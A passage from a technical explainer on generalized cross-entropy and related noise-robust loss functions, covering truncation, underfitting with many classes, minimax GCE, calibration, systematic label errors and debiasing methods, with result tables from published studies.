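Zhang and Sabuncu used k = 0.5. They started dropping examples after 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100, when they also first cut the learning rate, and repeated step 2 every 10 epochs. To compute p, they used the model from the epoch with the best validation accuracy so far. Each round adds little computation, since it needs only one pass through the data without training.

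Here is one round of training on five examples at q = 0.7 and k = 0.5, where L_q(k) = 0.549. The pull is the weight p^q(1 − p) from the section on gradients.

| Example | p | GCE | GCE − 0.549 | Decision | Pull before | Pull after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat, labelled "cat" | 0.95 | 0.050 | −0.499 | keep | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary dog, labelled "dog" | 0.70 | 0.316 | −0.234 | keep | 0.23 | 0.23 |
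| Unusual dog, labelled "dog" | 0.30 | 0.814 | +0.264 | drop | 0.30 | 0 |
| Cat, labelled "dog" | 0.02 | 1.336 | +0.787 | drop | 0.06 | 0 |
| Horse, labelled "deer" | 0.60 | 0.429 | −0.120 | keep | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The round removes the mislabelled cat, but also the unusual dog, whose label is correct. Removing the dog changes the next training step more, because GCE already gave the cat almost no weight. The dog returns in a later round if the model learns enough from other dogs to raise p above 0.5. The other wrong label, on the horse, stays because the model has already begun to memorise it, and the horse now has the strongest pull of all five examples. Dropping examples should therefore start after the model has learnt the main patterns but before it has fitted many wrong labels.

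A higher k removes more wrong labels but also more correct ones, so the best value depends on the noise. The estimate of η from relabelling gives a rough check on k. For example, if 30% of the labels are wrong and a round drops 60% of the examples, at least half of the dropped labels were correct, which suggests that k is too high or the first phase was too short.

### What the cut-off gained in the 2018 tests

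The largest gain came in the 100-epoch test with a small network, described earlier. Zhang and Sabuncu copied this set-up from a study by Wang and colleagues and reported the accuracy after the last epoch, not the best accuracy. In the runs with truncated GCE, they began dropping examples after about 10 epochs, when the validation loss had levelled off.

The test used two kinds of noise, both at a rate of 40%. With closed-set noise, every mislabelled image belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With open-set noise, the mislabelled images came from CIFAR-100 and had random CIFAR-10 labels, so none of the ten labels would have been right. Data collected by web search often contain images that fit none of the classes.

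| Method | Closed-set noise | Open-set noise |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| Forward correction | 77.8% | 64.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 78.2% | 79.3% |
| MAE | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Truncated GCE | 79.1% | 79.6% |

Plain GCE had been overfitting the wrong labels long before the last epoch, and truncated GCE with the same q finished 14 points higher on closed-set noise. The mislabelled images that truncated GCE dropped contributed nothing to the gradient, so further training could not gradually fit them.

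Forward correction did well on closed-set noise but barely beat log loss on open-set noise. It assumes that each image has a true class among the ten and that the label is a corrupted version of that class, but the CIFAR-100 images have no true class among the ten. Truncated GCE can drop an image without identifying its true class. Its lead over the method of Wang and colleagues is small in both columns. The figures for that method, log loss and forward correction come from the earlier study, not from new runs.

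The cut-off helped much less when training stopped early. In the main experiments, which used a larger network and kept the best epoch on a noisy validation set, the cut-off raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise from 87.1% to 87.6%. On CIFAR-100, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 points across the four noise rates. The gain was large only on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, where accuracy rose from 64.1% to 67.9%. With a usable validation set and moderate uniform noise, early stopping provides most of the benefit. The cut-off is more useful when training has to run long or when validation data can't be used to decide when to stop.

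### Other versions of the cut-off

The same idea works with other losses. *AlleNoise* (2024), which introduces a text-classification benchmark with real label errors, includes a baseline that clips log loss at a maximum value λ. This is truncated GCE in the limit of q = 0, with k = e^(−λ). According to the paper, the method still uses every training example, but a clipped example has no gradient, so it contributes nothing to that step. If clipping begins at the start of training, λ must be above log c, the loss of a model that gives all c classes equal probability. With ten classes, λ must be above 2.3, which is equivalent to k being below 0.1.

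*Learning from Noisy Labels via Dynamic Loss Thresholding* (2021) describes a method that warms up with log loss on all the data and then drops the examples with the highest losses. Test accuracy fluctuated after the warm-up, which the paper attributes to the sudden change in the mix of examples. The method therefore gradually lowers the share of examples it keeps, over several epochs.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Distantly-Supervised Named Entity Recognition with Noise-Robust Learning and Language Model Augmented Self-Training*, tested GCE and the cut-off separately. Their model marks the names of people, places and organisations in text, and its training labels came from matching words against a knowledge base, which misses many names. They used q = 0.7 and k = 0.7, trained on all the labels at first, and then updated the list of dropped words at regular intervals. On the news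 dataset CoNLL03, the full method reached an F1 score of 0.854. It scored 0.833 without the cut-off, and 0.830 with the cut-off but with log loss in place of GCE. The two parts thus contributed about equally. Both differences are more than twice the standard deviation between runs, 0.009, though Meng and colleagues measured that before a final stage of training on the model's own predictions. Results changed little for k between 0.5 and 0.9. (Cut-offs on next-word probabilities in language models raise separate problems, which a later section covers.)

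On cleanly labelled data, the cut-off mostly removes hard examples. In *How to tackle an emerging topic?*, Ficek, Liu and Collier (2022) trained a model on noisy, automatically labelled text with GCE and the cut-off, then fine-tuned it on hand-labelled Covid news with GCE alone. With 100 hand-labelled sentences, F1 rose from 56.7 to 66.7 compared with using those sentences alone. With 2,100, it rose only from 74.6 to 76.8. These gains come from both the extra data and the training method, and Ficek and colleagues did not test how much the cut-off contributed.

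## Recognising and repairing underfitting

Truncated GCE cannot train a network from scratch, and plain GCE has a milder form of the same problem. Plain GCE gives little weight to labels to which the network assigns a low probability p. In an untrained network with c classes, p is near 1/c for every label, so at q = 0.7 the GCE gradient starts at 0.20 times the log-loss gradient for ten classes but only 0.008 times for a thousand. If training never gets past this weak start, the model underfits, meaning that it does not learn to predict even the correct labels.

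### Why more classes make it worse

In *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023) worked out how the initial p depends on the number of classes, c. In a new network, the scores behave like random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, however many classes there are. But softmax divides by a total that grows with every class, so a label with a score of 0 starts at a p of about 1/(1 + 1.65(c − 1)), where 1.65 is the average of exp(z) for a score z drawn from that distribution. This gives 0.06 for ten classes, 0.006 for a hundred and 0.0006 for a thousand, so a typical label starts somewhat below 1/c.

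With a hundred classes, each wrong class starts at an average probability of 0.01, which is already close to its target of zero. Nearly all the learning therefore has to come from raising the labelled class's score, but GCE's gradient on that score is small.

Raising the learning rate may not repair underfitting, because it multiplies every example's weight by the same factor. With a thousand classes, the weight of an example under MAE grows about 250-fold between the start of training and its peak at p = 0.5. At q = 0.7 it grows 40-fold. A learning rate high enough for the model to start learning is therefore likely to be far too high once some examples reach the middle of the range. *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that scaled-up MAE still failed to converge on CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform noise, although scaling did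 help on CIFAR-10.

On clean CIFAR-100, MAE failed to reach in 2,000 epochs the accuracy that log loss reached after seven. Zhang and Sabuncu used the Adam optimiser, which should largely compensate for a gradient that is merely small overall. MAE's failure therefore also suggests that the imbalance between examples' gradients matters as well as their overall size. Under MAE, the examples that the model learns first have much larger gradients than the rest and dominate training.

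### Telling underfitting from memorisation

Underfitting shows in the training accuracy. Ou and Zhang trained the same network with different losses on clean labels, after rescaling the losses so that each had a largest weight of 1:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-100, training | CIFAR-100, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 99.98% | 92.96% | 99.97% | 71.02% |
| GCE | 99.97% | 92.78% | 99.90% | 70.14% |
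| MAE | 98.67% | 91.93% | 10.32% | 9.85% |

On CIFAR-100, the network trained with MAE was almost as inaccurate on its training images as on new ones. Low training accuracy with a small gap to test accuracy indicates underfitting. The network was large enough, since it fitted nearly every label when trained with log loss. Ou and Zhang estimate that the average update under MAE was about one three-hundredth of its size under log loss. GCE did not underfit, so it can work with a hundred classes.

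With noisy labels, the benchmark for training accuracy is the share of correct labels, not 100%. The table gives three idealised outcomes for a hundred classes, 40% uniform noise and q = 0.7.

| State of the model | Training accuracy | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned nothing | 1% | 1.37 | 1% |
| Fits the correct labels and ignores the wrong ones | 60% | 0.57 | high |
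| Has memorised every label | 100% | 0 | lower than at its peak |

A model that has learned nothing has a loss of 1.37, and the loss can never exceed 1.43. A loss curve that stays flat near these values probably means that the model has not begun to learn, though it may look as if the run has converged.

Test accuracy over the course of training also helps distinguish underfitting, where it stays low or rises slowly, from memorisation, where it rises and then falls. Accuracy that never falls does not prove that training succeeded. In one test by Ma and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, a robust version of log loss did not overfit, yet it was less accurate in the end than ordinary log loss, which overfitted badly. Large differences between random seeds are another warning sign. On CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, Staats and colleagues report a standard error of 6.2 points for MAE and 0.3 for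 GCE.

A model can underfit and memorise wrong labels in the same run, and training accuracy can't then distinguish the two problems. It helps to relabel some training examples but keep their original labels for training, then track the average p, the probability the model assigns to the original label, separately for correct and incorrect labels. The model is underfitting if p stays low on the correct labels, and memorising if p rises on the incorrect ones. A second run at a lower q is a good check, because it should raise p on the correct labels if the first run was underfitting.

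### Lowering q for many classes

The cheapest repair is a smaller q. Staats and colleagues choose it without training anything. They take a setting that works, q = 0.7 on a hundred classes, and calculate the average pull on a label whose score is 0 in a new network. Then they look for the q that gives the same pull with a thousand classes, which turns out to be 0.48. A close approximation is

new q = old q × log(1.65 × old c) / log(1.65 × new c)

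(Their appendix gives the matched pull as 0.279. The formula for the gradient gives 0.028, so the decimal point seems to have slipped, but 0.48 is right.)

They tested the result on WebVision, a collection of web images in a thousand classes with real label errors, using a little over a million of its pictures:

| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Log loss | 62.6% |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 13.3% |
| GCE, q = 0.48 | 64.9% |
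| GCE, q = 0.7, with a scheduled bias | 62.0% |
| MAE, with a constant bias | 58.7% |
| MAE, with a scheduled bias | 62.7% |

Changing only q took GCE from near-failure to 2.3 points above log loss. The formula is less convincing when going from ten to a hundred classes, because it would lower q from 0.7 to about 0.38 even though 0.7 works for both. It is best used to choose an initial q when there are many more than a hundred classes. Training with log loss for the first few epochs also overcomes GCE's weak start.

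### Changing the scores instead

The bias in that table is the other repair that Staats and colleagues propose. During training, they add a constant ε to the label's score before softmax, which makes every label look more probable than the network thinks it is. With the code from the previous section and c classes, this takes one line:

```python
loss = gce_loss(scores + eps * F.one_hot(labels, c), labels, q)
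```

For MAE, the bias ε added to the label's score is chosen so that an untrained network gives the label a probability of 0.15 on average. This requires ε = 0.5 for ten classes, 3.0 for a hundred and 5.2 for a thousand. At test time there is no label, so the network's scores are used without the bias.

On CIFAR-100 the bias cured underfitting but gave up much of the robustness. These are accuracies after the last epoch, with uniform noise:

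| Loss | Clean | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 75.9% | 63.1% | 46.5% | 24.7% |
| MAE | 6.8% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| MAE, ε = 1.5 | 74.8% | 68.3% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| MAE, ε = 3.0 | 76.5% | 61.1% | 44.2% | 26.5% |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 73.9% | 69.4% | 61.2% | 41.5% |

With the calculated bias ε of 3.0, MAE beat log loss on clean labels but did worse than it at 40% noise. At that noise level, MAE did better with half the bias, and plain GCE did better still. Staats and colleagues concede that their calculation tends to make ε too large. In effect, ε is another setting that trades speed for robustness, much as q does.

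A large bias also leaves the model underconfident. With ε = 5.2, a label reaches p = 0.9 in training when its p without the bias is only 0.05, and further training does little to raise it. The scheduled version lowers ε in steps from 5.2 to 2.3 over 66 epochs and then repeats the cycle, so that the network relies less on the bias.

Ou and Zhang found a change that avoids much of this. They work with the log-odds of the label, log(p/(1 − p)), which start at about −6.5 with 400 classes. The bias is equivalent to adding a constant to the log-odds. Ou and Zhang instead multiply them by a fraction before calculating the example's weight. Either change can raise the starting point to −1.6, where MAE's weight is 0.14 instead of 0.0015. But by the time an example reaches p = 0.5, adding the constant has cut its weight to 0.007, while multiplying leaves it at 0.25, so the model keeps learning from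 it.

They compared the two on subsets of WebVision, with one run for each figure:

| Loss | 50 classes | 200 classes | 400 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 66.4% | 70.3% | 70.2% |
| MAE | 3.7% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| MAE, constant added | 60.8% | 59.3% | 47.3% |
| MAE, log-odds multiplied | 66.7% | 71.9% | 71.9% |

With 200 and 400 classes, unmodified MAE scored exactly at chance. The multiplied version matched or beat log loss throughout. It was also robust to artificial noise, reaching 60.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, compared with 1.3% for unmodified MAE.

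### Normalised and asymmetric losses

Before these repairs, researchers mostly tried to design better losses. Ma and colleagues divide a loss by its sum over all possible labels:

normalised loss = L(label) / Σ_j L(class j)

A normalised loss always adds up to 1 over all labels, so it is symmetric and the theorem for uniform noise applies to it. However, it underfits. Ma and colleagues correctly explain that the normalised log loss can fall while p stays the same, because the denominator can grow instead. The denominator is smallest when the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, although they write that it is largest then. With ten classes and p = 0.5, the normalised loss is 0.026 if the other nine classes share the rest equally. If one of them has 0.42 and the other eight have 0.01 each, the loss is 0.018, almost a third lower with p unchanged.

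One remedy adds two robust losses together. An "active" loss acts only on the label's probability, while a "passive" loss also explicitly lowers the probabilities of other classes. Normalised log loss plus MAE is one such pair. Ou and Zhang object that the distinction depends on how the formula is written. The same MAE loss counts as passive when written as a sum of differences over all classes, and as active when written as 1 − p, where p is the label's probability. They suggest instead that the combination works because the two losses have strong gradients at different times. Normalised log loss starts with large gradients that fade quickly, while MAE's start tiny and peak later. On clean CIFAR-100, normalised log loss alone reached 29.7% test accuracy and MAE alone 9.9%, but the combination reached 68.3%.

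In the 2020 tests on CIFAR-100, the combination matched GCE at q = 0.7 up to 40% uniform noise, and at 80% noise it reached 25.5% accuracy against GCE's 16.2%. On the first 50 classes of WebVision, it scored 62.4%, compared with 58.9% for log loss and 53.7% for GCE. But the balance between its two parts had to be retuned for each dataset, with far more weight on the active part as the number of classes grew.

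Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*, blamed underfitting on symmetry itself, which they considered too strict a condition. They ask for less. Whatever mixture of labels a picture receives, the best prediction has to be complete certainty in the most common one. This gives robustness as long as the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. GCE does not qualify, because it leaves some probability on the rarer labels, but a modified version can:

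asymmetric GCE = ((a + 1)^q − (a + p)^q) / q

The constant a keeps the slope finite at p = 0, but it also brings back MAE's weak gradients early in training, because an example's weight is proportional to p when p is well below a. For CIFAR-100, Staats and colleagues took a = 0.00001 and q = 0.5 from the literature, which makes the loss almost identical to GCE at q = 0.5. In their runs it scored 2.4 points higher than GCE at q = 0.7 on clean labels and 8.5 points lower at 40% noise. With other settings the loss underfits badly. Ou and Zhang got 51.3% on clean CIFAR-100 with settings tuned for it and 3.8% with worse ones.

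Neither family has removed the need for tuning. When Staats and colleagues reused the settings from CIFAR-100 on all thousand classes of WebVision, a normalised loss combined with MAE reached 1.0% accuracy, and normalised log loss with asymmetric GCE reached 7.5%. The second combination rose to 63.9% only after they recalculated its four settings. The 2024 paper *Active Negative Loss* again starts from the finding that a normalised loss on its own underfits. Lemire Paquin and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal by Ye and colleagues to replace the MAE part with a normalised "negative" cross-entropy. Hu and Ma (2026) show that with a combination of normalised log loss and an asymmetric loss, accuracy on noisy CIFAR-100 still levels off or falls late in training, as it does with GCE. For someone already using GCE, lowering q is simpler than switching to either family.

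### Minimax GCE

Bondugula and colleagues locate the trouble in softmax. A loss is convex in a score if its curve bends upwards everywhere, like a bowl, which means that the pull on the score never grows as the fit improves. Log loss is convex in this sense. For GCE with softmax, the second derivative with respect to the label's score is

p^q (1 − p) [(1 + q)p − q]

The second derivative of the loss with respect to the labelled class's logit is negative whenever p, the predicted probability of that class, is below q/(1 + q). An example's weight in the gradient peaks at the same value of p. At q = 0.7 the loss is concave in that logit for every p below 0.41, and practically all of an untrained network's examples fall in that range.

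Their method, minimax GCE, keeps the loss formula and replaces softmax with a link function that depends on q. (A link function turns scores into probabilities.) In the notation used here,

u_i = (1 + q(z_i + φ))^(1/q)

with u_i set to 0 where the bracket is negative. The number φ is the same for all classes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. As q goes to 0, the link becomes softmax. At q = 0.7, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse give φ = −2.12 and probabilities of 0.89, 0.11 and 0, where softmax gave 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

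The loss is then −(z_y + φ), where z_y is the label's score. For "dog" this is 1.12, the same value the GCE formula gives for the new probability. For "horse", whose probability is 0, it is 2.12, which is above ordinary GCE's limit of 1.43 at this q. Once the probability reaches zero, the loss keeps rising linearly as the label's score falls, so making GCE convex removes its upper bound.

No formula gives φ directly, so each training step has to search for it:

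1. Find φ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that must contain it.
2. Calculate the probabilities u_i.
3. Raise each of them to the power 1 − q and rescale the results to add up to 1. Call these v_i.
4. Use v_i as the gradient for the score of each class, and subtract 1 for the label's class.

With log loss the gradient has the same form, except that v_i is the softmax probability. Here, raising the probabilities to the power 1 − q flattens them first. The next table compares the size of the resulting gradients for the label's score at q = 0.7. In its last two rows, a ten-class model assigns a probability of 0.9 to cat and splits the rest equally among the other nine classes.

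| Example | Log loss | GCE with softmax | Minimax GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 10 classes | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Untrained, 1,000 classes | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.999 |
| The cat, labelled "cat" | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| The cat, labelled "dog" | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The scores have slightly different meanings under the two links, so comparisons are reliable only within a column. Minimax GCE avoids the weak gradients at the start of training, whatever the number of classes. Ordinary GCE limits the effect of a wrong label by giving it almost no gradient, whereas minimax GCE gives it an almost full-strength gradient but keeps the gradients of the correct labels nearly as strong, so that together they can outweigh it. Any convex loss has to work this way, because its gradient cannot be smaller for an improbable label than for a well-fitted one. Minimax GCE may therefore memorise wrong labels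 in long runs. The published accuracies don't test this, because they come from the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

The name comes from the derivation, in which Bondugula and colleagues minimise the worst expected loss over all distributions whose average features lie within some tolerance of those in the training data. If the true distribution is among them, the minimum is an upper bound on the error rate of a classifier that draws its answers at random from its own probabilities. Their proof requires a tolerance parameter of at least 1.36 for 95% confidence that the true distribution is included, and a larger one for a network with many features. They train with 0.00001, so their guarantee does not cover the models they tested. The loss is convex only in the scores, which a deep network computes in a non-convex way, so nothing here ensures that training finds the best parameters.

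### Minimax GCE in tests

At q = 0.71, close to the usual default, minimax GCE learned faster than GCE on clean CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), and the difference was larger with more classes. It also did clearly better on Clothing1M and on the first 50 classes of WebVision, where Bondugula and colleagues followed the training set-up of Ma and colleagues. Since both methods used q = 0.71 throughout, minimax GCE may have a smaller advantage over GCE with a well-chosen q.

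The fairer comparison chose q by cross-validation for each method. It includes a convex form of MAE, which uses the minimax approach at q = 1. These are average test accuracies over five runs with uniform noise:

| Dataset | Noise | Log loss | GCE | Minimax GCE | Convex MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 92.7% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 89.6% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
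| Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 87.4% | 89.7% | 88.7% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 83.7% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0% | 93.5% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 20% | 93.2% | 93.4% | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 40% | 90.9% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 64.4% | 62.2% |
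| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 58.9% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 42.3% | 51.4% | 52.7% | 42.0% |

Most of GCE's disadvantage disappeared once it could use a suitable q. GCE and minimax GCE each did better in four of the eight noisy comparisons, and several of the gaps are within the variation between runs. Minimax GCE's clearest gain was on CIFAR-100 at 20% noise, and GCE's were on Fashion-MNIST. On clean CIFAR-100, GCE and log loss were level. In a separate test on tabular data with a small network, minimax GCE led by 4 points on clean letter recognition (26 classes), but GCE did better on noisy census data (two classes).

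Convex MAE (last column) reached 57.6% on CIFAR-100 at 20% noise, while softmax MAE reached only 15.8% in Zhang and Sabuncu's 2018 experiments. Both groups trained a ResNet-34 for 150 epochs from a learning rate of 0.01 and kept the best epoch on noisy validation labels. The 2018 runs lowered the learning rate twice, while the 2026 runs held it fixed, limited the size of the gradients and used a different penalty on large parameters. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 42 points, especially as log loss and GCE both did worse in 2026 than in 2018. Much of MAE's failure therefore seems to come from pairing it with softmax. Running softmax MAE in the 2026 set-up would test this directly, but Bondugula and colleagues did not report such a run. Convex MAE was still unreliable, as it did no better than log loss at 40% noise.

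### Calibration

Bondugula and colleagues also measured calibration with an error that compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies for every class. Lower is better:

| Dataset | Noise | Log loss | GCE | Minimax GCE | Convex MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 33.5% | 8.6% | 2.5% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 25.3% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 68.3% |
| SVHN | 40% | 32.6% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 77.9% |
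| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 22.2% | 22.9% | 22.2% | 60.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 4.3% | 33.8% | 24.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 6.1% | 37.2% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

On the three ten-class datasets, models trained with log loss were poorly calibrated at 40% noise, as expected, because log loss reproduces the frequencies of the noisy labels. GCE exaggerates those frequencies, which improved calibration here.

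On noisy CIFAR-100, log loss was by far the best calibrated, although it was also the least accurate or close to it. Two errors probably offset each other. A network that gets only half the pictures right tends to be overconfident, and label noise lowers the confidence a network learns from log loss. GCE has no such offset, and its calibration error was 37% at 40% noise. Minimax GCE was better calibrated than GCE in every noisy row here, but not on the tabular datasets. On MNIST at 40% noise, with a small network, the error was 1.4% for GCE and 10.5% for minimax GCE. Anyone who needs usable probabilities has to check them against correct labels, whichever loss they train with.

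## When the labels are wrong in a systematic way

Systematic errors cause a different failure from underfitting. The model learns the wrong labels early, and GCE then makes them harder to unlearn. GCE gives little weight to labels with a low p, which helps only if wrong labels are hard to predict. They are hard to predict under uniform noise, because nothing in a photograph of a cat indicates which of the nine wrong labels it received. But if raters make the same mistake whenever an input has some visible feature, the model can learn that mistake. The wrong labels then get a high p, and many of the labels that GCE gives little weight are correct ones that break the pattern.

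### Raters who favour the longer answer

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers and a model learns to predict their choices. In 70 pairs the better answer is longer, and the raters always choose it. In the other 30 the better answer is shorter, and the raters choose it 18 times but wrongly choose the longer one 12 times. The noise rate is therefore 12%.

The longer answer wins 82 of the 100 comparisons, and length is much easier to learn than quality. Suppose that early in training the model gives the longer answer a probability of 0.9 in every pair. The table adds up the weights p^q(1 − p) for each group of labels:

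| Pairs | p | Log loss | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 where the longer answer is better, labelled correctly | 0.9 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 12 where the shorter answer is better, labelled wrongly | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 18 where the shorter answer is better, labelled correctly | 0.1 | 16.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The first two groups push the model towards the longer answer, and the third, the 18 correct exceptions, pushes it towards the shorter one. Under log loss, the push towards the shorter answer is larger (16.2 against 8.2), so the model comes to rely less on length. At q = 0.7 it is smaller (3.2 against 7.6), so the model relies on length even more.

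A model that had learned only about length would settle at a probability of 0.82 for the longer answer under log loss. Under GCE with q = 0.7, it would settle at 0.994, because GCE exaggerates the label frequencies. GCE would also leave little net pull towards quality. The pull of the correct labels minus that of the wrong ones would be 0.9, compared with 25.2 under log loss. A real model learns about length and quality at the same time, so the difference would usually be smaller.

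A flexible model that minimizes expected loss would still choose the better answer in every pair, because most labels are correct even where the shorter answer is better. If the raters were wrong in 18 of those 30 pairs instead of 12, no choice of q could help, and a higher q would make the model more confident in the worse answer. The same reasoning applies to a confident tone if raters who cannot check an answer tend to choose the one that sounds more confident.

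### Confusable classes in the 2018 experiments

Zhang and Sabuncu tested class-dependent noise as well as uniform noise. On CIFAR-10 they mislabelled some images as a similar class, such as trucks as automobiles. On CIFAR-100 they gave each mislabelled image the label of the next class in the list. The table shows average test accuracies over five runs, with q = 0.7. The last two columns show forward correction, first with the true error rates and then with estimated ones.

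| Dataset | Noise rate | Log loss | GCE | Truncated GCE | Correction, true rates | Correction, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 89.5% | 90.4% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 86.1% | 85.5% | 87.1% | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 80.1% | 76.7% | 82.3% | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 66.5% | 68.4% | 68.9% | 71.1% | 46.0% |
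| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 59.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 71.1% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 51.4% | 61.5% | 61.9% | 70.8% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 42.7% | 47.2% | 47.7% | 70.8% | 34.4% |

On CIFAR-10, GCE's small lead over log loss turned into a 3.4-point deficit at 40% noise. A 40% rate in this set-up means that 20% of all labels are wrong, and GCE had reached 89.8% accuracy with 20% uniform noise. The change in noise pattern therefore lowered GCE's accuracy by 13 points, compared with 7 for log loss. On Fashion-MNIST, GCE was 0.3 to 0.6 points below log loss at all four noise rates.

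Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the networks became falsely confident in wrong labels because the noise replaced labels with those of very similar classes. They did not test this, but the gradient weights show how it could happen. Suppose that, for an image of a cat, a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "cat" and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over nine classes. A wrong label then has p = 0.03. Its weight is 3.2 times that of a correct label under log loss, but only 0.4 times under GCE at q = 0.7. If the whole 0.3 goes to "dog", the ratio for that wrong label falls only from 2.3 under log loss to 1.3 under GCE. A p of 0.3 is close to 0.41, where GCE's weight is largest.

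The cut-off at 0.5 would remove that "dog" label as long as the model still gives "cat" a higher probability. This may explain why truncated GCE beat plain GCE by 5.5 points at 40% noise.

GCE still beat log loss on CIFAR-100 at every noise rate, by up to 10 points. Neighbouring classes in the list need not look alike. For example, apples come just before aquarium fish in the dataset's usual alphabetical order. This fits Zhang and Sabuncu's explanation, although the two datasets also differ in their number of classes and training schedules.

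When the error rates are known, correcting for them works much better than changing q. At 40% noise, correction with the true rates beat GCE by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and by 24 on CIFAR-100. Correction with estimated rates worked well enough on CIFAR-10 but did worse than log loss on CIFAR-100. With 100 classes, there are 9,900 possible rates of mislabelling one class as another, far too many to estimate from a few hundred relabelled examples.

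### Learning from Failure

GCE's bias toward easy patterns can also be useful. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) uses GCE to train a model that relies on a misleading cue, then uses that model's mistakes to train a better one. In Colored MNIST, one of its datasets, nearly every digit has the colour assigned to its class, and the few others have a different colour. All the labels are correct, but a network can predict most of them from colour alone.

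When 1% of the training images were exceptions to the pattern linking colour and digit, a network trained with log loss to recognise the digits reached 50.3% accuracy on test images where colour gave no information. A network trained on data without the colour pattern reached 96.4%. When the task was to name the colour, the link between digit and colour did almost no harm. Nam and colleagues conclude that a cue misleads a network only if it is easier to learn than the intended task. The loss on typical examples quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on exceptions rose at first and then fell. The loss on mislabelled examples follows a similar course under uniform noise.

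The method trains two networks at once. For each batch of examples:

1. Update the first network with GCE at q = 0.7, so that it concentrates on examples it already finds easy.
2. Compute the log loss of both networks on each example. Call these B for the first, biased network and D for the second.
3. Give each example the weight B/(B + D).
4. Update the second network with log loss multiplied by these weights.

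Suppose the first network gives a typical example p = 0.99 and the second gives it p = 0.8. The losses are 0.01 and 0.22, so the example's weight is 0.04. If the two networks give an exception p = 0.02 and p = 0.5, respectively, its losses are 3.91 and 0.69, so its weight is 0.85. The second network therefore learns mostly from the exceptions. In practice, Nam and colleagues smooth the losses with a moving average to keep training stable.

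The next table gives accuracies on test images without the misleading pattern. Corrupted CIFAR-10 pairs each class with a type of image damage, such as fog or pixelation. The middle column shows results for the same two-network method when the first network is trained with log loss instead of GCE.

| Dataset, 1% exceptions | One network, log loss | Two networks, first with log loss | Two networks, first with GCE |
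|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 50.3% | 49.9% | 74.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 22.7% | 25.2% | 41.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | 20.7% | 22.9% | 41.3% |

Without GCE, the method gained almost nothing. A network trained with log loss eventually learns from the exceptions too, so its mistakes no longer identify them. The GCE network stayed close to chance on the exceptions. This is good evidence that GCE at its usual setting can keep a network from learning correct but unusual examples.

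The method also helped on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. Accuracy at recognising hair colour rose from 52.5% to 81.2% on faces that go against the correlation. The same problem can arise in medicine. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) describes a network trained to detect pneumonia that quickly learned which source each X-ray came from. The paper uses GCE to capture that shortcut in one model so that a second can avoid it.

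### What later work found

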